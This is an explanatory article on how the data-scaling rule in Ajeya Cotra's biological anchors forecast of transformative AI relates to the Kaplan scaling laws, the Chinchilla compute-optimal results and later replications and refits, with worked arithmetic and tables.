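# Scaling laws in the biological anchors forecast: what compute-optimal training results changed

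## What is the biological anchors forecast, and where does a scaling law enter it?

Biological anchors is a method of forecasting when highly capable AI will arrive. It compares the computation needed to train such an AI with quantities from biology, chiefly the computation a human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, developed the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a four-part draft report. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that with such AI the world economy, which now doubles roughly every 25 years, would double every two and a half.

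As a proxy for that event, Cotra forecasts the year when some developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were at work. She therefore has to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when anyone will be able to pay for it.

To estimate when someone could pay for the necessary computation, Cotra extrapolated three trends, which Anson Ho lays out in a 2022 summary for the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Combining these trends with her estimate of the computation required, Cotra arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052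 and about 78% by 2100. In her post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

As of 2026, the forecast's middle date looks too late. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to algorithms improving several times faster than Cotra had assumed. That assumption is in the half of the forecast that deals with paying for the training, while the scaling law is used in the other half, which estimates how much computation the training takes.

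### Parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. N is the number of parameters in a model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Training means repeatedly feeding the model data and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. A language model's data are split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and its task is to predict the next one. D is the number of tokens, or more generally of data points. Training lowers a score called the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next.

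A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Running a standard language model on one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So the total training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as these quantities grow. To find one, researchers train many models, holding some quantities fixed and varying others. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that performance follows a power law in each quantity as long as the others are not the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten multiplies the other by a fixed factor, wherever you start. On a log-log plot, where both axes are marked off in factors of ten, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the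 exponent. This appeals to forecasters because they can extend the line past the data, but the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every factor of ten.

Suppose now that a developer has a fixed budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Since C is about 6 × N × D, that budget could pay for any of these runs:

- 100 million parameters and 200 billion tokens
- 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens
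- 10 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens

Suppose the losses are 2.8, 2.6 and 2.9 (invented figures, but of a realistic size). The billion-parameter model has the lowest loss of the three. The smallest model has too few parameters to make good use of so much text, and the largest is trained on too little text to set its parameters well. The compute-optimal split between parameters and text is the one that gives the lowest possible loss for a given compute budget. Repeating the exercise at larger budgets yields a rule for how much data a model of a given size should have, and Cotra needed a rule of that kind.

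### The six anchors

Cotra gives six answers to the question of how much computation the training would take.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that one brain performs between birth and about age 32, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by about a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP if the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm. The short-horizon neural network anchor is the computation needed to train a model somewhat larger than the brain on a task where feedback comes within seconds or minutes. The medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors use the same model, but feedback takes hours or days for the medium horizon and months or years for the long. The genome anchor also assumes that feedback takes years and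 that the model needs about as much computation to run as a brain, but it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the forecast, and they all run through the same chain of steps.

### From a brain to a training run

The forecast starts with the brain's computing power, for which Cotra uses a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The argument behind the estimate is simple: the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. Carlsmith's range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

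Cotra then estimates that running the model takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. The factor of ten is a judgement. She allows a factor of about 100 because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compares cameras with eyes), then divides by ten because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does.

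The forecast estimates a model's parameter count from the compute needed to run it. In typical networks, each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Each parameter would therefore use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra uses about 30 FLOP per second per parameter, which puts N at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 has.

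Cotra used a scaling law to estimate how much data a model of that size would need, because nobody had trained one nearly that large. She used a power law fitted to smaller models, D = K × N^x, where D is the number of data points, N is the number of parameters, and the data exponent x is about 0.8. In one worked example she sets K at 1,700, so a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs around 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

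The last step turns data into compute:

C = F × H × D

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into one useful data point. F × H is therefore the computation needed per data point, and D is the number of data points training requires.

Cotra tries the formula out on something much smaller than transformative AI, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposes a running cost of 10¹¹ FLOP per second, 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. The law gives about 65 billion data points, each costing 3,600 × 10¹¹ FLOP, for a total near 2 × 10²⁵. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that is $200 million, which she thinks explains why nobody had done it. (Anyone checking the sum should know that the printed line has 10¹¹ in the place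 of the parameter count. Her answer only comes out with 3 billion.)

For the transformative model with a short horizon (median 32 seconds), the same multiplication gives 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra's median is about 10³¹, twenty times lower. The gap is a factor of seven at the medium horizon and two at the long horizon. Some mismatch is expected, because Cotra combines probability distributions for every input, including K and x, and a single worked example need not fall at their centre. The medians are still only rough, and summaries of the report differ. Ho gives 10³² and 10³⁷ for the short and long horizons, while Cotra gives 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

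### Effective horizon length

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. In her interview with Filan, she describes H as the time a model has to act before anyone can see whether it succeeded. A language model predicts a word and is scored immediately. A model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game to learn whether it won. A student works on a hard problem for an hour before checking the answer. In the longest case, an animal lives for years, and its whole life counts as one data point, which is whether it reproduced.

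Cotra treats horizon length separately from ordinary noise in the feedback. If half the labels in a set of photographs are wrong, a model needs more photographs, but it can process them in parallel, and existing scaling trends already reflect much of this noise. Horizons are different because they have been getting longer. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 had an effective horizon of about seven seconds, and by 2020 the systems playing StarCraft and Dota had horizons of minutes. Cotra did not want to build the short horizons of past tasks into a forecast about harder tasks.

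Her case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and standard training is nowhere near that efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. Developers may therefore have to use meta-learning, which means training a model to have its own, better way of learning. Natural selection seems to have tuned that ability in animals over generations that each lasted months or years, and telling which of two similar models learns better could take a similar amount of experience.

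There are several arguments against this. People can reward a sensible intermediate step without waiting for the final result. Long tasks can also often be split into short ones. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), imagines a model that learns only to add a good next sentence to a half-finished essay, then writes whole essays by repeating that step. OpenAI's Dota system beat human players in games of about twenty minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, mostly through excellent short-term tactics. Karnofsky thinks Cotra's handling of the question tends to overestimate the compute needed and give too late a date.

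Cotra lets H range from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years, and divides that range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. The short horizon runs up to about 17 minutes, the medium horizon from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years. Each part corresponds to one of the neural network anchors.

### How much of the forecast rests on the law

Cotra then weights the anchors by how plausible she finds them. The table lists her medians and weights and shows which anchors need a rule for training data.

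| Anchor | Where model size comes from | Uses the scaling law? | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | No size assumed | No | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain | Yes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Bytes in the genome | Yes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain | Yes | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain | Yes | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | No size assumed | No | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

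The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The lifetime median is 10²⁸, not 10²⁷, because Cotra gave less probability to very cheap training runs under every anchor. She reasons that if a million dollars were enough, some company would have done it already.

Anchors that depend on the scaling law therefore carry three quarters of the total weight. The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total training compute directly from biology, so revising the law cannot change their estimates, though it could perhaps change their weights. One of Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime anchor only 5% is that a brain-sized model would have to learn from far less data than the law implies.

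The genome anchor uses the law, but the exponent matters less there. A model with 750 million parameters is within the range of sizes that researchers had already trained, so the law needs little extrapolation. The exponent matters much more for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is more than 1,000 times the size of GPT-3.

In the neural network anchors, a larger model also needs more compute for each data point and, by the scaling law, more data points. With an exponent of 0.8, a model ten times larger needs 6.3 times the data and about 63 times the compute, while with an exponent of 1 it needs ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. The Chinchilla results of 2022 pointed to an exponent of 1, as Jacob Hilton noted in a comment on nostalgebraist's (2022) post *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

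## Where did the report's rule for training data come from?

According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra based her rule for training data on a mix of machine learning theory and empirical results. The empirical work closest to what she needed was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), then six months old. It measured how a language model's loss falls as its parameters, data and training compute grow. Cotra knew the work early. Kaplan and his colleagues thank her for discussions and feedback on drafts, and one of them, Dario Amodei, was a technical adviser on her report.

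Their paper, though, contains two conflicting rules for how training data (D) should grow with model size (N). D grows as N^0.74 under one and as about N^0.37 under the other. If a model becomes a thousand times larger, the first rule requires about 170 times as much data and the second about 13 times.

### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the same kind of network as GPT-3, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 20 million documents or 23 billion tokens. The smallest subset they used had 22 million tokens. A standard run processed about 131 billion tokens, so a model trained on the full collection went through it nearly six times.

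They found three power laws, one for each thing that can hold a model back:

- With plenty of data and long training, the loss falls as N^−0.076.
- With a large model and limited data, it falls as D^−0.095.
- With compute limited but well spent, it falls as C^−0.050.

The loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, and doubling the data by about 6%. People were impressed by how straight the trend lines were. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and the parameter trend over six. The data trend, which matters most for Cotra's rule, covered the narrowest range, a little over two orders of magnitude by the researchers' own account.

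### Enough data to avoid overfitting

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training text that do not recur in new text. Larger models overfit more on the same text. To measure how much more, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on subsets of their collection and stopped each run once its loss on unseen text no longer fell. They then compared each result with the loss the same model reaches when data is practically unlimited. The increase in loss from limited data depended almost entirely on N^0.74 divided by D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times the data to keep that increase the same.

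The exponent 0.74 is a ratio of two others. If the loss falls as N^−a when parameters are the limit and as D^−b when data is the limit, then N^a and D^b must grow in proportion so that neither becomes the limit. D must therefore grow as N^(a/b). When Kaplan and colleagues fitted parameters and data together, they got 0.076 for a and 0.103 for b, a ratio of 0.74. Their separate fits, listed above, give 0.076 / 0.095, or 0.80. Cotra's central value is also 0.80, though she may have derived it another way.

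They also put a level on the rule. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point end up with losses about 0.02 apart, so a penalty smaller than that hardly matters. Keeping the penalty below it takes

D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 23 billion tokens, nearly all the data the researchers had. The constant of 5,000 is less certain than the exponent because it depends on the chosen tolerance of 0.02, and because the researchers did not tune the standard techniques for reducing overfitting as they varied model and data size.

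This rule is about how much *different* text a model needs. It doesn't cover how many times the model should go through that text, and therefore how much compute the training takes. Kaplan and colleagues warned that following the rule would not usually be the most efficient way to spend compute.

### The best use of a fixed budget

Their other rule relates model size directly to the compute budget. Every training run gives a curve of loss against compute used so far. Kaplan and colleagues compared the curves for models of different sizes and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also corrected for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates. The best size grew as C^0.73. A second calculation, from a formula they fitted to the learning curves, gave an exponent of 0.71.

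The data exponent follows from the compute formula in three steps:

1. C = 6 × N × D, so D = C / (6 × N).
2. N grows as C^0.73, so D grows as C / C^0.73, which is C^0.27.
3. If N grows as C^0.73, then C grows as N^(1/0.73), so D grows as N^(0.27/0.73), or about N^0.37.

In general, if the best N grows as C^a, the data exponent is x = (1 − a) / a.

So a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times the data. With a billion times the compute, the model should be nearly four million times larger and the data only 270 times. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Large models learned more from each token than small ones did, so the most efficient use of compute was to train a large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above where it would eventually have settled. Researchers at the time usually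 trained until the loss was perhaps within 2% of that point. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with this practice, their recipe would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) later showed that Kaplan et al.'s compute exponent was too high, mostly because they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and used small models. Even a modest error in this exponent, a, matters a great deal to a forecaster, because the data exponent is 0.37 when a = 0.73, about 0.8 when a = 0.56, and 1 when a = 0.5. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that the biological anchors method extrapolates so far that it needs this exponent more precisely than anyone can easily measure it.

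### Where the two rules collide

The two rules conflict as compute grows. Ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger, which needs 3.5 times the data to avoid extra overfitting. Training that model on that much data takes 19 times the compute, but only ten times is available. A developer who starts with more data than the model needs can manage with the shortfall for a while, but not indefinitely.

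Kaplan and colleagues noticed the problem and discussed it in a short section called "Contradictions and a Conjecture". According to the compute trend, the loss in well-planned runs falls as C^−0.050. The data in those runs grows only as C^0.27, and according to the data trend, the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach with D tokens falls as D^−0.095. The lowest loss the data allows therefore falls only as about C^−0.03. Since the predicted loss falls faster than this limit, the compute trend eventually predicts a lower loss than the data allows.

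"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the crossing at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with about a trillion parameters and about a trillion tokens of data, and said these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. The crossing was a long way off at the time, since the paper's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. But GPT-3, which came out later the same year, used about a third of the compute at the crossing.

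"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives two interpretations of the crossing. The obvious one is that the laws fail at or before that point. The more speculative one is that a trillion-parameter model might have learned everything reliable that text contains, and that its loss, about 1.7, would be close to the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training can remove. On either interpretation, the compute-optimal rule should not be extended far past a trillion parameters. Training larger models would help only if the data grew faster than the rule prescribes.

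### Why a forecaster would choose 0.8

Cotra's model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 300 times the parameter count at the crossing. The table shows how many tokens each rule gives for that size and two smaller ones. The last two rows use versions of her own rule, one from the worked example with K = 1,700 and one from a replica of her model.

| Rule | 1 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | 300 trillion parameters |
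|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting, exponent 0.74 | 23 billion | 3.8 trillion | 260 trillion |
| Compute-optimal, exponent 0.37 | 18 billion | 230 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Worked example, exponent 0.8 | 27 billion | 6.8 trillion | 650 trillion |
| Replica, exponent 0.8 | 0.6 billion | 160 billion | 15 trillion |

At a billion parameters, where Kaplan and colleagues had data, their two rules nearly agree, but at 300 trillion they differ by more than a hundredfold. The compute-optimal rule gives 1.9 trillion tokens at that size, or one token for every 160 parameters, which looks implausibly low. It also contradicts the paper's own scaling laws. The compute trend predicts a loss of about 1.1 for that run, but under the data trend, no model trained on 1.9 trillion tokens can get below about 1.4.

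So for a model this large, 0.74 is the better guide of the two, and there were reasons to go somewhat higher. The separate fits above give 0.80. Kaplan and colleagues also mention research from 2017 in which data needs grew faster than model size, which would mean an exponent above 1. They had no theory to support their laws, called the effect of data at very large model sizes "mysterious", and said it was hard to know when to trust the laws.

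Lukas Finnveden made much the same choice in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a December 2020 post that projects how later versions of GPT-3 would score on benchmarks. Finnveden used the formula that combines parameters and data, and assumed that models beyond about a trillion parameters process their data only once. The argument is that such large models learn all they can from a text on the first pass and would only overfit on a second. If a model processes everything once, the two meanings of D coincide, because the amount of different text it needs equals the number of tokens it processes. The overfitting rule then becomes a rule for compute as well.

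The argument for 0.8 is reasonable but indirect. Nobody had measured a compute-optimal exponent of 0.8 for language models. The only measured exponent was 0.73 for model size against compute, which implies an exponent of 0.37 for training data against model size. The argument for 0.8 depends on the measured relationship no longer holding somewhere beyond the largest models in the study.

### The prior over exponent and level

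Finnveden rebuilt Cotra's model in an online estimation tool, and reports her distribution for the exponent as normal, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. In Finnveden's replica, the line starts at a trillion-parameter model, which needs about 160 billion (10^11.2) data points. The standard deviation of that estimate is 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation is 5 billion to 5 trillion.

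The central figure comes to 0.16 tokens per parameter, about a tenth of GPT-3's 1.7. Taken literally, the middle of the prior implies that a model nearly six times the size of GPT-3 would need about half as much training text as GPT-3 did.

A ratio of 0.16 tokens per parameter fitted what people believed in 2020, though it looks strange now. The compute-optimal rule of Kaplan and colleagues gives a trillion-parameter model between 0.1 and 0.4 tokens per parameter, depending on which of the paper's constants one uses. By the same rule, GPT-3 was trained on too much text. Finnveden described 300 billion tokens as "inefficiently much data" for GPT-3 and the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained on the same amount. The replica's prior therefore roughly matches the compute-optimal rule at the point where that rule breaks down, and beyond that point it has roughly the slope of the overfitting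 rule.

The worked example in Cotra's report does not fit this picture. At a trillion parameters, it requires 43 times as much data as the replica. It stays within a factor of three of the overfitting rule at all three sizes in the table. The two levels may come from the two rules, but that is a guess.

Her published medians do not settle which level her model used. With the replica's level, C = F × H × D gives about 5 × 10³⁰, 5 × 10³³ and 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP for the three neural network anchors. These are roughly 2, 6 and 20 times lower than her medians, whereas the worked example overshot all three. Astral Codex Ten reports that her scaling law gives H × 10³⁰ FLOP for a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, which implies 10¹⁴ data points. That is 2.5 times what the replica gives and 17 times less than the worked example gives, so it favours the replica. The two levels differ by a factor of 43, which is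 only slightly more than one standard deviation of this prior, but anyone who compares old and new estimates should check which level the old one started from. Finnveden's 2022 recalculation started from the lower one.

The exponent's distribution is wide too. When the Chinchilla results came out, nostalgebraist at first thought their finding of linear growth was a large change for biological anchors. After looking up the prior again, nostalgebraist called it "pretty broad", with substantial weight on linear and faster-than-linear growth, and thought the results less relevant than before. A normal distribution with these values gives about a 16% chance to an exponent above 1, and 31% to one above 0.9. An exponent of 0.37 or lower gets less than 2%, so Cotra had nearly ruled out the 2020 compute-optimal rule as a guide to very large models. The exponent that replaced it was one standard deviation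 from her mean.

The replica fixes the level of the data requirement at a trillion parameters, so the exponent matters more the further a model is from that size. At 300 trillion parameters, raising the exponent by one standard deviation, from 0.8 to 1, multiplies the data by about three, while raising the level by one standard deviation multiplies it by about 32. Compute is proportional to data in Cotra's formula, so a new estimate of how many tokens a trillion-parameter model needs could change her totals much more than a new exponent.

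## What did the compute-optimal results find, and have they held up?

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-estimated both the exponent and the level in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. In Cotra's notation, the data exponent is about 1. They tested the result by training a model called Chinchilla, a name people now also use for the scaling laws.

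Other researchers have since found one real mistake in the work, worked out why Kaplan and colleagues had reached such a different answer, and mostly confirmed the exponent, though the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less settled.

### Three estimates of the best split

The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of those Kaplan and colleagues trained had fewer than 100 million.

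Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50.

Their second method uses equal-compute curves:

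1. Fix a compute budget C. They used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. Spend that budget on models of many different sizes. Since C = 6 × N × D, a model with N parameters gets C / (6 × N) tokens, so larger models see less text.
3. Plot each model's final loss against the logarithm of its size. The points form a valley. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
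4. Repeat for the other budgets, then plot best size against compute on a log-log plot. The slope of the line through the points is the compute exponent.

The slope came to 0.49. For a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the line gives a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens.

For the third estimate, they fitted a formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs and got 0.46. The table shows what each method implies for the data exponent and for a model with a trillion parameters. The intervals cover 80% of the results from refitting on random subsets of the data.

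| Method | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Tokens for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 (0.488 to 0.502) | 1.0 | 21.2 trillion |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 (0.462 to 0.534) | 1.04 | 26.5 trillion |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 (0.454 to 0.455) | 1.2 | 94.1 trillion |

The 21.2 trillion tokens in the first row comes from the paper's main table. Training the model in that row would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the same model, the overfitting rule of Kaplan and colleagues gives 3.8 trillion tokens, and Finnveden's replica of Cotra's prior gives 160 billion. The main table also gives 3.7 trillion tokens for a model the size of GPT-3, twelve times what OpenAI used.

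All the figures for a trillion-parameter model are long extrapolations, because the largest budget in the equal-compute experiments was about 40,000 times smaller than the one such a model needs.

### The loss formula

The formula behind the third estimate is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs.

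The best split follows with a little calculus:

1. Since C = 6 × N × D, D = C / (6 × N). The loss at a fixed budget is then E + A / N^α + B × (6 × N / C)^β, which depends only on N.
2. A larger N lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.
3. Solving for N gives N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β)), where G = (α × A / (β × B))^(1 / (α + β)).
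4. The compute exponent a is therefore β / (α + β). The data exponent, (1 − a) / a, simplifies to α / β.

If α equals β, extra parameters and extra data reduce the loss at the same rate, the data exponent is exactly 1, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every model size. Otherwise, the best ratio changes as models grow, and a single figure such as 20 holds only near the sizes used to measure it.

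The exponent α / β has the same form as the one in Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting rule, where it was 0.74. They had a separate, much lower exponent for allocating compute efficiently, and the two rules eventually contradicted each other. The newer formula has only one exponent, which removes the contradiction, at least while a model sees each piece of text once.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

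DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. The three methods gave 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion, trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and compared it with Gopher.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Chinchilla also predicted text better on all 19 parts of a standard test collection. However, it was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, which may have included more of the test material, so the researchers put more weight on the question-answering results.

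The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. A smaller test avoids most of these problems. For 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, the optimal model size is about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' rule and about 2.9 billion under the new one. The DeepMind team trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

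Both tests show that developers had been making models too large for their budgets. They are weaker evidence for the exact exponent, because Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two runs at that scale. The team also found that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute budgets than a straight line predicts, so very large models may need even more data than the table suggests. When the team repeated the equal-compute experiment on a different collection of web text and on computer code, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53, respectively. This means that data should grow as model size to the power 1.0 for the web text and 0.89 for the code.

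### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

A compute exponent of 0.73 and one of 0.50 cannot both be right for large models. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and recorded losses along the way. A model partway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate and does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, but Hoffmann and colleagues never showed that this changes the exponent.

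Two groups looked into this in 2024, and both concluded that the schedule has little to do with it.

Pearce and Song attributed Kaplan and colleagues' high exponent to their leaving the vocabulary parameters, known as embeddings, out of both model size and compute. This omission hardly matters in large models, but it does in small ones. By a formula that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla paper's models, embeddings make up less than 4% of all parameters when the others number 1.5 billion, half when they number 10 million, and more than 80% when they number 1 million. The counted part of the model therefore grows faster than the whole as compute budgets grow, so the exponent comes out too high.

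To see how much too high, they used the Chinchilla loss formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes. When they left out the embeddings, they got a compute exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used. They then trained five real models, each with at most 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

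Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) recreated Kaplan and colleagues' experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They started from a similar setup and corrected one thing at a time, training models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs. They did this on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The last two columns of the table are for RefinedWeb.

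| Setup | Compute exponent, RefinedWeb | Compute exponent, OpenWebText2 | Data exponent | Best tokens per parameter across budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 original | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 7 to 50 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 10 to 39 |
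| Tune the optimizer for each size, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.01 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Omitting this layer from the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. A small model on a small budget should have finished training by then, so it needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. Optimizer settings caused a similar problem, because a fixed batch of half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates.

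Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached an exponent of 0.50 without learning-rate decay. Decay does reduce the loss, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two scaling laws.

Both groups put the true exponent near 0.5 and trace much of the error to uncounted computation in small models. They differ on how much that explains, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first found an exponent of 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73. Pearce and Song set out to explain the 0.73, and the uncounted computation alone nearly accounts for it. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned optimizer but restored both the uncounted computation and the long warmup, so in their account the warmup also contributed to the error.

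Nobody has settled how much each fault contributed, but this matters little for a forecast because all of the faults shrink as models grow. The last layer takes up a trivial share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and large models are less sensitive to optimizer settings. There is no reason to expect the old exponent to return at trillions of parameters.

Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased their results toward that ratio. They checked their tuning data for this effect and think it is small.

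### A mistake in the third estimate

The fitted formula had always disagreed with the other two methods. At Chinchilla's budget it gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Its interval of 0.454 to 0.455 was also suspicious, because it was extremely narrow and didn't contain the reported estimate of 0.46.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to redo the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They obtained 245 runs this way, dropped five outliers with very little data per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

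| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Compute exponent, β / (α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |
| Data exponent, α / β | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | about 70 | about 20 |

The DeepMind team's fitting program mistakenly averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers it was minimising so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit, as the team later confirmed. It also stopped early on each random subset of the runs, so the estimates barely varied and the interval was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind paper also rounded β from 0.2849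 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

With the refit, all three methods give a data exponent close to 1 and a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, the refitted formula gives about 16 trillion tokens, down from 94 trillion. The old formula therefore overstated the data requirement about sixfold at that size, and by more for larger models.

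The refitted constants also make it easier to see what went wrong with Gopher. Under the formula, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla the two amounts are nearly equal, at 0.08 and 0.075, and their total is lower.

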